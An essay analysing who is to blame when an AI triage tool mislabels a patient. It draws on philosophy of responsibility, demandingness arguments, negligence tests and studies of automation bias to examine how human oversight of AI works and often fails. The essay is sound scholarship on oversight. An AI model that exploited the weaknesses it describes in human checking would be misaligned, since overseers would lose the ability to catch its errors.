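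Suppose the triage tool does give reasons. A man of 45 comes in, and the nurse thinks he looks slightly unwell. The tool marks him as low priority because he walked in unaided, has a normal pulse, reports no chest pain and has no history of heart disease. A sensible colleague might say the same, so she confirms the label, and the man dies of a heart attack.

One of the stated facts might be false. Perhaps the man does have a history of heart disease, but another hospital never sent his records. The explanation showed the nurse that the tool had relied on his having no such history, so she could have asked him. Or the facts might be true, but the tool might have given them the wrong weight. Some heart attacks cause no chest pain, and a nurse who knows this could see from the explanation that the tool had relied too much on its absence. In both cases, blaming her is fairer than if she had seen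 only a label, but whether it is fair still depends on what a competent nurse would have noticed.

The nurse is harder to blame if the explanation misdescribes the tool. Nobody can simply read the reasons out of a large neural network. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations in similar cases and explaining that system instead, as the widely used method LIME does. But a simpler system can match the tool's recommendations without matching its reasons. The tool may really have marked the man as low priority because people from his district seldom got a hospital bed in the past. The nurse would then be checking reasons that played no part in the label, and she would find nothing wrong with them.

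Baum and colleagues could fairly reply that this isn't a reason explanation, since they require one to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation. But the nurse can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. She is in the same position as Herbert with his biased program, except that she feels better informed. The explanation only makes her look responsible, and the hospital could later point out that she had the reasons on her screen. Access to reasons can justify blame only if someone other than the operator tests whether the explanations are true.

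In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) question whether a machine can give reasons at all. They argue that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent can do it, and that a machine that cannot be responsible for its actions cannot answer for the worth of its outputs either. Baum and colleagues use "reason" in a weaker sense, for any information that helps determine the output, and this seems enough for a nurse who wants to know which facts to check. Still, the objection helps explain why a machine's reasons deserve less trust than those of a colleague, whom we can blame for making up a reason.

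### Four conditions of effective oversight

Knowing the machine's reasons is no use to an operator who can't do anything about its output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives a fuller list of what she needs. It assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and says that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button may be enough for a factory robot, but a stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
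- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: she can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly. Someone who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly has the other three but not this one.

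The paper treats the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility because most accounts of responsibility share three elements: a causal connection to the event, enough knowledge of the situation and some autonomy. Intentions are not among them, so the racist in the admissions office, who oversees the system badly, is still fully responsible for the harm he does. The paper therefore defines effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

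This is more a definition than an argument, and someone with a different theory of responsibility could reject it. It also leaves open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", which the paper says must vary with the context. That is reasonable, but two people could then accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether to blame a particular nurse. Someone can also be responsible in this sense without being at fault, since a nurse who catches an error is responsible for catching it.

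The conditions show how much an operator's responsibility depends on other people's choices. If she has only a few seconds to respond to each warning, she may not have time to understand it. If she must file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may let doubtful outputs stand because she has no good explanation to give. A system that is nearly always right can also encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. One remedy is to hide the output until she has made up her own mind. The paper also accepts that several people can be responsible for the same risk, so a hospital board can still be responsible when a nurse meets the conditions.

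### Grounds for doubt and authority to act on them

An operator may not need to understand the whole machine if she can tell when to distrust it. Because users often can't verify an output independently, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* that systems be designed to supply defeaters, information that undermines the reasons for relying on an output. An undercutting defeater shows that the system is unreliable in this case. For example, the triage tool could warn that its training records included very few patients like this one. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as a dangerously low oxygen reading from a separate device.

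Both of these are easier to act on than a list of the machine's reasons. If a warning tells the nurse to ignore the label and examine the patient, she doesn't have to work out whether the tool weighed his age correctly. But the designer must know in advance where the tool is weak to provide that warning. The nurse would get no warning for rare combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test, and the lack of one might even reassure her.

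In 2025 the same two philosophers proposed a standard of "operator contestability", under which operators need both grounds for contesting an output and the authority to act on them. The second requirement matters because an operator can know that an output is wrong and still be unable to change it. A junior nurse might see the low oxygen reading but need a doctor's signature to move the patient when no doctor is free to sign. She has met the epistemic condition, but blaming her for the delay would be unfair. Blame is not much fairer when an operator has authority but no grounds. Simpson's gunner had full authority to release the button but no time to learn of any reason to do so.

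### What a person in the loop can change

"In the loop" covers arrangements that give people very different amounts of influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies these arrangements using computability theory, the study of what machines can compute. It treats the human as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program can consult. A query to the human counts as real only if her answer can affect which outputs are possible. Stopping the machine doesn't meet this condition, because a stopped machine produces no output.

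In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries to the person. Its input alone determines the result, which the person can only let through or stop, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, the machine makes one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the output, as when the planner offers several routes to choose from. In involved interaction, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance, as when the driver and the planner work out the destination, stops and timing together. The corresponding mathematical terms are a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction, respectively.

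The mathematics doesn't capture everything that matters to a person. A program could ask someone 20 yes-or-no questions or present all 1,048,576 combinations of answers in one list at the end, and both could lead to the same result.

On this classification, the nurse with the confirm button is a trivial monitor if refusing a label only cancels it, but performs an endpoint action if refusing lets her choose another label. The hospital could describe both arrangements to the public as "a nurse makes the final decision".

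The paper accepts that a "trivial" task, such as stopping a machine, can be crucial for safety. One of its examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel who was supposed to take over if anything went wrong. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who was allegedly watching a phone, had been looking down for about six seconds. The paper objects that the law held the driver liable but not the company.

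A driver who was watching the road could have braked, so the driver had causal power even though the job was trivial monitoring. It seems fair to blame the driver for watching a phone instead. But it would be unfair to blame a driver for failing to react to a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact, or for the decision to rely on a bored human as the last safeguard, which the driver didn't make.

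The paper recommends involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. It also claims that the more often human and machine exchange information, the harder it unavoidably becomes to say whose contribution caused a failure. This trade-off may sometimes be avoidable. If the hospital kept a record of the nurse's answers, the developer could sometimes rerun the tool with one answer changed and see whether the label changed. Even when nobody can tell whose contribution mattered, someone may still be to blame.

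### Meaningful human control

The conditions so far have mostly been about the operator, but meaningful human control is a condition on the whole system of people and machines. The phrase became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops one from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia stops her from leaving the house to help a neighbour fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats the machine as part of the process through which people act.

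Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system can be right most of the time and still fail this condition. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a triage tool that had learned who used to get a hospital bed might perform well for years and then fail the kinds of patients the hospital used to neglect.

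The relevant reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of lawmakers rather than the operator's, and they may be bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is plainly guilty.

The second condition relies on tracing, which means basing responsibility for a later event on an earlier choice the person made while she still had control and knowledge. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but she is responsible for the crash because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to systems with many people. They require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects.

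The same person must understand both what the machine can do and that they are responsible for how it is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the military's responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because of poor training. They say this leaves a responsibility gap. A hospital could easily have the same problem if the developer knew that the tool missed certain heart attacks, but the nurse who expected to answer for her decisions didn't know.

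This is probably not always a gap in blame, though. Not feeling responsible is a poor excuse. As worded, the condition requires only that the programmers can understand that others may blame them, and they surely can. If they kept quiet about a dangerous weakness, they would deserve that blame. The example works better as a warning about how such accidents happen.

Tracing can also place duties on operators before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and later can't avoid a collision may be responsible for it. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and designers have a matching duty not to make the checks unduly difficult.

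*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) adds epistemic justice to the requirements for medicine. This means, roughly, treating people fairly as sources of knowledge. A ward might fall short of it if staff trusted a low-priority label over a patient who kept telling them something was badly wrong.

### Which conditions the nurse meets

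Applying these conditions to the triage case requires a few more details. Suppose the tool shows the nurse a label without reasons, and she can replace the label with another, which makes this an endpoint action. Suppose also that nobody has taught her where the tool tends to fail, and that the patient who died had no obvious signs of serious illness.

| Condition | Does the nurse meet it? | Why |
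|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes | She could have moved the patient to a more urgent queue |
| Epistemic access | Only in general | She knew that some labels would be wrong, but had no sign that this one was |
| Self-control | Probably | She was free to refuse any label, though her attention may have slipped late in the shift |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | She wanted to catch errors, although she also had to keep the queue moving |
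| Access to the tool's reasons | No | She saw only the label |
| Grounds for contesting the label | No | The patient looked well and the tool gave no warning |
| Authority to contest it | Yes, at least formally | She could change labels, but the board might discourage nurses from doing so often |
| Tracking | Not hers to meet | It depends on what the tool responds to, which the developer and the board can influence and she can't |
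| Tracing | Not through her | She expected to answer for her decisions but did not know the tool's limits |

The nurse is therefore responsible for confirming a label she knew had a small chance of being wrong, but she can hardly be blamed for that, since confirming labels was her job and nearly all of them were right. She is not responsible for making a dying man wait, because she had no way of knowing she was doing so.

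The answer would be different if he had looked seriously ill. She would then have had grounds to reject the label, and it would be a weak excuse that the tool gave no reasons for it. The case is less clear if he looked well but a short examination would have revealed the emergency. She could have discovered this patient's emergency, but whether she should have depends on how many such examinations she had time for.

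## How much checking can fairly be demanded of one person?

In the triage case, the nurse could have discovered the fatal error only by examining the patient, and she had no more reason to examine him than the other 119 patients with the same label. Written out as an argument, the Demandingness Problem is:

1. The nurse is to blame for missing the error only if she had a duty to check that label.
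2. Nothing distinguished it from the other low-priority labels, so she had a duty to check it only if she had a duty to check them all.
3. It would be unfair to demand that she check them all.
4. Therefore, she is not to blame for missing the error.

The conclusion does not apply to patients who look seriously ill, and it does not show that she may leave every patient unchecked.

People who accept the third premise may mean that nobody could check so many labels in one shift, that the work would be too great a burden on the nurse even if she could do it, or that she would be doing other people's work, since the board and the developer also have a duty to keep patients safe. These complaints need different remedies. A second nurse would make the checking possible, but the work might still be exhausting. Extra pay might make up for exhausting work, but it would not make it fair to leave her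 with the developer's share.

### Hours and errors

Suppose a check takes 6 minutes and always reveals whether the label is right. Suppose also that the tool can flag the 30 labels with the lowest confidence scores, and that these contain 1.5 of the 2 errors on average.

| What the nurse checks | Time per shift | Errors found on average | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 low-priority labels | 12 hours | 2 | 6 |
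| 12 of them at random | 72 minutes | 0.2 | 6 |
| The 30 flagged labels | 3 hours | 1.5 | 2 |
| The 90 labels without a flag | 9 hours | 0.5 | 18 |
| All 120, with a tool ten times as accurate | 12 hours | 0.2 | 60 |

The nurse cannot check all 120 labels, because that takes 12 hours and her shift lasts 10. Most philosophers accept that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. This case is slightly unusual because she could have made any one of the checks, including the one that mattered. If she had done nothing else all shift, she could have checked 100 labels, but she had no way of knowing which 20 to skip.

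She could easily check 12 labels at random, but would find an error only about once every five shifts. The patient who died would have had a one in ten chance of being in the sample. A nurse who skipped these checks out of laziness would be at fault, but doing them probably wouldn't have saved him. Random checks are more useful to the hospital, which could add up the results over many shifts and see whether the tool's error rate was rising.

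The flags change the argument more, because the nurse can have a duty to check a flagged label without having a duty to check all 120. If the patient who died had a flagged label and she had three hours free for checking, she has little excuse. If his label had no flag, she has a better excuse than if no labels had been flagged, because she had good reason to spend her time on other patients.

The complaint that full checking is impossible depends on how long each check takes and on the nurse working alone. If a check took 5 minutes, she could do all 120 in exactly one shift. If a second nurse checked 100 labels in a shift, the first would have 20 left, which would take her two hours.

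Sometimes no number of staff would be enough to check a machine's result. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours from patterns in scans that no doctor can see. A doctor told to verify the result by looking at the scan can't do so, however long she looks. Htin warns that a regulator who requires people to do what they can't reliably do is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. The triage nurse is in a better position because she can examine the patient.

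### The cost to the nurse

If a check took 4 minutes, the nurse could check every label in 8 hours and have 2 hours left for the rest of her job. She could then object that the duty took too much of her time, but not that it was impossible.

Part of this burden is tiredness. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers who used AI. It linked a high degree of oversight to 12% more mental fatigue, and some workers described a "fog" that made it hard to think. The increase is modest, and nurses may not react the same way. Hallsworth also worries about professionals who have to supervise judgements they used to make themselves, such as radiologists who sign off an AI's reading of a scan. A triage nurse might similarly lose the part of her job she trained for and keep the tedious part.

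A more accurate tool can make this worse. The nurse finds one error in every 60 labels with the original tool, but one in every 600 with a tool ten times as accurate. Patients are safer, but she could check labels for six shifts before finding a mistake. Hallsworth mentions a paper that suggests paying someone to supervise an AI costs more as the AI becomes more accurate, so a less accurate one may sometimes be the rational choice. That would be a strange choice for the hospital, because it would be accepting ten times as many errors to make them easier to find.

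Philosophers have mostly discussed demandingness in connection with consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best overall results. Taken strictly, it seems to require well-off people to keep giving to charity until they are nearly as poor as the people they help. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes limiting this demand with an "agent-centred prerogative", which allows a person to give her own interests more weight than other people's, up to a certain proportion. If the proportion were ten to one, she could refuse a sacrifice that would help others nine times as much as it would hurt her, but not one that would help them eleven times as much. Scheffler does not say what the proportion should be.

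This gives the nurse little help with any single check, which takes six minutes and might save a life. Her difficulty is that she has 120 to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* discusses a similar case, in which someone walks past a long series of ponds and finds a drowning child in each. If the good done by each rescue is more than ten times the rescuer's sacrifice, the same is true of the whole series, so a fixed ratio never allows her to stop.

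One solution is to say that the more a person has already given up, the greater the benefit must be before morality can require her to give up more. A nurse in the ninth hour of her shift could then skip a routine check that she would have owed in the first hour, but she still could not ignore a patient who was obviously getting worse. This seems better than limiting the total sacrifice that morality can require, because someone who had reached that limit could let a child drown rather than spend a dollar.

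Much of the burden of checking falls on other patients rather than the nurse. While she re-examines a man with a sore wrist, the 80 patients whom the tool did not mark as low priority are waiting for her. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, how demanding a duty is depends only on the burden it places on the person who has it. The delay to the other patients therefore does not make the duty demanding, but it is a reason to think that checking every label would be bad nursing.

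### The cost to the patients

Sobel argues in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* that people who make this kind of complaint consider only some of the burdens. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of Joe's. Many people think a moral theory is too demanding if it requires Joe to give up the kidney. But hardly anyone thinks a theory that lets him keep it is too demanding on Sally, even though it allows her to die, which is a greater loss than Joe's.

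Sobel concludes that the objection cannot be about the size of the burden, because anyone who makes it must already believe that the burdens morality requires people to bear matter more than the burdens it allows to fall on those who go without help. This belief may be true, but the objection assumes it and so cannot support it.

The same applies to the hospital. Requiring the nurse to check every label would ruin her shift, but requiring her to check only 12 would leave patients to suffer from 1.8 errors on average, and one of them may die. If we simply add up the burdens on the nurse and the patients, it is far from obvious that the strict rule demands more.

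The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply to Sobel, which is that a duty makes demands on the person it applies to, so only the effects on her are relevant to whether it is too demanding. This explains how philosophers use the word "demanding", but not why the nurse's exhaustion should count for so much when we decide what she owes to a patient. Sobel presses this point in a later article, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, where he says defenders of the objection must explain which burdens count as especially demanding and why morality should give them priority.

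He also gives a good example of why people find the objection convincing. Harriet Tubman, who had escaped from slavery, made between 13 and 19 journeys back to Maryland and rescued between 70 and 300 people, risking her life each time. She could probably have made one more journey, but it would be outrageous to call her selfish for not doing so. It would be almost as outrageous to blame a nurse who had checked 100 patients without a break for missing an error in the next label.

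The burden of checking may be a weaker excuse if the nurse harms the patient by confirming a wrong label than if she only fails to rescue him from the tool's mistake. Most of us accept that we must avoid harming people even when this requires a great sacrifice. Sobel takes up the philosopher Shelly Kagan's point that decent people do not resent being forbidden to kill a rich uncle, however much they would gain. But the hospital could change the software so that labels took effect unless the nurse objected. She would then let a wrong label through by doing nothing, and it would be odd if this changed what she owed the patient.

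The nurse has one good answer to Sobel that Joe does not have, which is that the board could pay someone else to check the mislabelled patient's label. In the example, only Joe can provide the kidney Sally needs. Sobel is right that the patient should not be harmed just because the nurse is overworked, but it does not follow that she should have to do the extra checking herself.

### Fair shares

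In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) thinks that complaints about excessive demands do little more than defend the status quo. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures results by people's well-being, and he thinks its real fault is that it makes unfair demands on people who do their part when others do not. He sees helping others as a collective task in which each person has to do only as much as she would have to if everyone else were doing their duty.

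Suppose the developer should have made the tool flag doubtful cases and the board should have provided two nurses. Each nurse would then have had 15 flagged labels to check, which would have taken 90 minutes. In fact there are no flags and only one nurse. To find the same number of errors, 1.5 on average, she would have to check 90 labels at random, which would take 9 hours. If Murphy is right, she owes the patients 90 minutes of checking, and the other seven and a half hours are work that the board and the developer left undone.

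This describes what is wrong with her position better than saying that she is tired. She might be willing to do tiring work and still object that two other parties saved money by leaving it to her.

But under Murphy's limit, people sometimes owe too little. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you and another person could save someone's life for $10 each, but the other person refuses to pay. If you owe only your fair share, you don't have to pay the full $20. A blog post, *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), similarly objects that while it may be unfair for you to pay more because someone else behaved badly, it is also unfair for the person in need to suffer because of it, and they would suffer much more than you.

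A nurse with a free hour at the end of a quiet shift shouldn't stop checking just because she has done her 90 minutes. It is harder to say how much more she should do. The $20 case is easy because the extra $10 is trivial and sure to save a life. Another seven and a half hours of checking would leave her one hour for everything else, and would probably not save anyone on any particular shift.

Even if a nurse ought to do more than her share, the people who left her with the extra work are in a poor position to blame her for not finishing it. A board that hired one nurse when it should have hired two can't excuse itself by saying she should have worked twice as hard, and it can't make the whole job her fair share by writing it into her contract. Murphy's principle therefore needs an independent account of what each party ought to have done.

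### Whether the checks are worth paying for

Nothing so far shows that the hospital should pay for all this checking. American courts often use a test named after Judge Learned Hand to decide whether someone took reasonable care. Under this test, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L).

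Suppose that a nurse's time costs the hospital $50 an hour, that each undetected error has a 1% chance of causing a death, and that a death counts as a $1 million loss. (One of the two mislabelled patients in the triage case did die, which was very unlikely under this assumption.) Checking all 120 labels takes 12 hours and costs $600. It catches two errors, which would otherwise cause an average loss of 2 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $20,000. It is therefore fair to demand the checks, and it would still be fair if they cost thirty times as much.

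The nurse cannot make all these checks herself, but the hospital can afford to have somebody make them. She may therefore be right that the duty is impossible for her, but that does not excuse the board. It would need a different excuse, for example that it had tried to hire more nurses and found none, or that the $600 would save more lives in another department.

These figures also make the objection that checking is too burdensome look weaker for a single check. Six minutes of the nurse's time costs the hospital $5, and a check prevents an average loss of about $167. If the burden on her is also worth $5, the benefit to patients is about 33 times as large. Scheffler's prerogative would not excuse her from the check even if it let her give her own interests ten times the weight of the patients'. To be excused, she would have to appeal to the number of checks she had already made.

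Full checking stops being due once the tool is about 33 times as accurate as the original. With a tool ten times as accurate, full checking still costs $600 and averts $2,000, so it is due even though it takes 60 hours to find each error. With a tool a hundred times as accurate, it averts only $200, so it is not due. If that tool flagged 30 labels that contained three-quarters of its errors, checking only those would cost $150 and avert $150, which is exactly break-even.

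The values are invented, and the result depends on them. If a death counted as a loss of $10 million, fully checking the tool that is a hundred times better would avert $2,000 in losses and would again be required. The figure of $50 an hour also leaves out the nurse's fatigue and any harm to patients who wait while she checks others.

Some people will object to putting a price on a death. Htin acknowledges that some scholars prefer other tests of negligence, such as those based on corrective justice, but uses this one because it turns a vague duty into a decision about resources. That helps a board that has to set a budget, but is less helpful to the family of a patient killed by an unchecked error from the hundred-times-better tool. The hospital could have predicted about one such death in every 5,000 shifts, and under the test it was right not to pay for full checking.

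The test also does not determine who should take the precaution. Htin borrows the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Htin argues that a developer can make a system easier to interpret for much less than its users would together have to spend on overseeing it, but gives no figures. The flags show how this could be true, because the developer builds them only once and every hospital that uses them can find three-quarters of the errors in a quarter of the time.

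### Demanding jobs

A critic might say that the nurse has no right to complain because she chose the job. Scheffler suggests something similar in a footnote, where he says that people who make promises or voluntarily take on special obligations ordinarily give up the right to put their own interests first. They may neglect those obligations only when doing so is in the general interest. By this standard, the nurse may skip checks to treat someone whose need is more urgent, but not to rest her feet.

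This is a good reply to a nurse who knew that the job consisted of checking a machine, but a weaker one to a nurse who joined the ward before the board bought the tool, because she agreed to assess patients, not to audit software. And no nurse can do 12 hours of work in 10, whatever she agreed to. If the board had asked her to promise that she would, the board would be more at fault than she was.

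Another reply is that professional duties are often demanding. Surgeons finish operations that last all night, and nurses treat people with dangerous infections. We admire them for it, but we also expect it of them, so a duty can be very hard on a person without being unfair. But professions with demanding duties usually limit them. Airlines can't schedule a pilot for unlimited hours, however dedicated she is, because an exhausted pilot endangers passengers. The comparison therefore supports giving the nurse a demanding job with limits.

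Others say that nobody should use a machine that nobody can oversee properly. On this view, the demand falls on the board, because the nurse can't do the checking. This is right when the machine is worse than the people it replaces and nobody can catch its errors, but it is too strong as a general rule. If nurses working without the tool would have missed four emergencies instead of two, taking it away because nobody can check all of its labels would leave patients worse off.

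The word "oversee" is also unclear here. One nurse can't check every label, but the hospital can check a sample, have her examine the flagged patients, and stop using the tool if errors become more common. The board shouldn't treat her confirmation as a safeguard without giving her time to check anything. Even with time, she may let a wrong label through because of automation bias.

### Demands on the people who choose the machine

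Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that people who decide to hand a task to a machine are responsible for the harm it does, even if nobody foresaw it, because they authorised it to act in their place. Her account does not require anyone to check outputs. It concerns systems that act without direct human control, so it applies to the triage tool only by extension. When a manager authorises a system's use as policy, Porter says the relevant decision may be the manager's rather than that of the person who hands over the task. In the triage case, this suggests that the relevant decision was the board's rather than the nurse's.

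Porter considers the objection that it is intolerable to hold people responsible for a machine's harm as if they had done it themselves. She replies that being responsible in this sense means having to answer for the decision to use the machine, and that this is not too much to ask of someone who made such a serious decision. There might be too many people involved to find them all, so she limits the group to those who made the final decision at each stage, when the system was designed, approved and put to use. She suggests requiring them to name themselves and keep records of how they decided.

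This part of her account seems reasonable. It takes a board member far less time to explain why the hospital bought the tool than it takes a nurse to check 120 labels, and board members can prepare the explanation in advance.

Porter's standard for blame is much stricter. As a rule of thumb, people who decide to use an autonomous system are blameworthy for the harm it does unless their decision was praiseworthy. Besides avoiding negligence, they must have included moral values in their assessment of the risk, and the system must serve a purpose good enough to justify imposing that risk on others. People who played a smaller part in the decision would bear a smaller share of the blame. Porter defends this standard by pointing out that these machines can cause serious harm in surprising ways, with little human control. She adds that a less demanding account would make "agency-laundering" easier,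 which means using a technology to hide one's own responsibility for a bad outcome.

The worry about agency-laundering is a good reason to make people answer for their decisions, but it does not show that they deserve blame. A board might buy the triage tool for an ordinary reason, such as shortening queues, after careful tests showed that it was no more dangerous than the old system. This decision seems acceptable but not especially praiseworthy, and Porter's rule of thumb leaves little room for such decisions. The board's blame for an unforeseeable death would depend on whether shorter queues were a good enough purpose.

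She also considers the objection that her standard would paralyse people, because almost everything we do imposes some small risk on others. She answers that the harms are serious even when they are unlikely, and that a fault may be present in every system of the same type, so many people face the same risk. But driving also imposes a small risk of serious harm on many people, and we don't blame a careful driver for an unavoidable accident, even if the trip was only to the cinema. Her point about shared faults is better, because a driver's mistake usually affects one journey, while a mistake in the triage tool could recur in every hospital that buys it.

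Others might object that the standard is too lenient because nothing could justify the risk of using an autonomous system. Porter thinks this goes too far, since some of these systems could save lives or relieve people of exhausting work. A more practical worry is that any company can invent a story in which its decision was praiseworthy. Porter admits that technology companies' marketing is full of such stories, but replies that persuading people that a decision was praiseworthy does not make it so. That is true, but the patient's family would still need some way to tell whether the decision really was praiseworthy. The records she wants decision-makers to keep would help, particularly if they had to write them before anyone was hurt.

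## Do human overseers catch machine errors, and who is blamed when they do not?

A nurse who has time to check a label may still confirm a wrong one because she has already seen the tool's answer. This is automation bias, which takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on the machine's bad advice, as the nurse does here. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

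### How often people catch wrong advice

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms and saw an AI's suggested rating for each on the standard scale for breast scans. The researchers had made 12 of every 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

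If the triage nurse does as well as the very experienced radiologists, she will find about 0.7 of the 1.5 errors that the 30 labels flagged as doubtful contain on average. If she does only as well as the inexperienced ones, she will find 0.3. The hospital should probably still pay for the checks, because on the earlier figures they cost $150, and finding 0.3 errors prevents an average loss of $3,000. But in either case she would miss most of the errors, even though she had looked at every flagged patient.

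The radiologists also had more chance than she does to become suspicious, because three in ten of the suggestions they received were wrong, while only one in 60 of the tool's low-priority labels is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

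Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, and the others did so in 90.5%.

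The 76.1% includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the physicians did as well as the control group on those, they were right about 62% of the time on the three cases with bad advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the rate among those who read the bad advice was probably lower. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, matters little because the researchers planted the errors themselves. The small sample and the lack of real patients are more serious limitations.

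A much larger experiment suggests that the design of the task affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and participants sceptical of AI caught more errors.

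If the hospital lets a nurse replace a label, rather than only cancel it, she has more control over what happens to the patient. But replacing a label is more work, so she may object less often.

Distrust of a correct machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A good overseer therefore has to recognize correct outputs as well as doubt wrong ones.

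Some people are better than others at catching machine errors. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think military education may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered for the survey, and people who get into West Point may already have differed from the public.

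*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas many of the other studies paid online workers to do tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. This is a good reason not to apply the worst results directly to nurses. But wrong suggestions badly misled the radiologists, who were experts reading ordinary scans.

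Explanations may not help much either. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a tendency to trust advice from anyone. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. A nurse who follows wrong advice from a tool might therefore have followed it just as readily from a consultant.

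### Green's case against oversight policies

Doubts about human checking predate these experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Green and Chen gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

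Green later reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he argued that people cannot do what most of these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies give false reassurance, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the results. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before using an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review.

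Later results support a weaker version of Green's first claim. People catch some errors, but they miss too many for a hospital to treat their approval as proof that an output is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. None of these experiments tests his second claim, which is about institutions. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the European Union's AI Act, repeats his warning by calling oversight potentially "an illusion of control", but it argues the point without measuring what agencies do.

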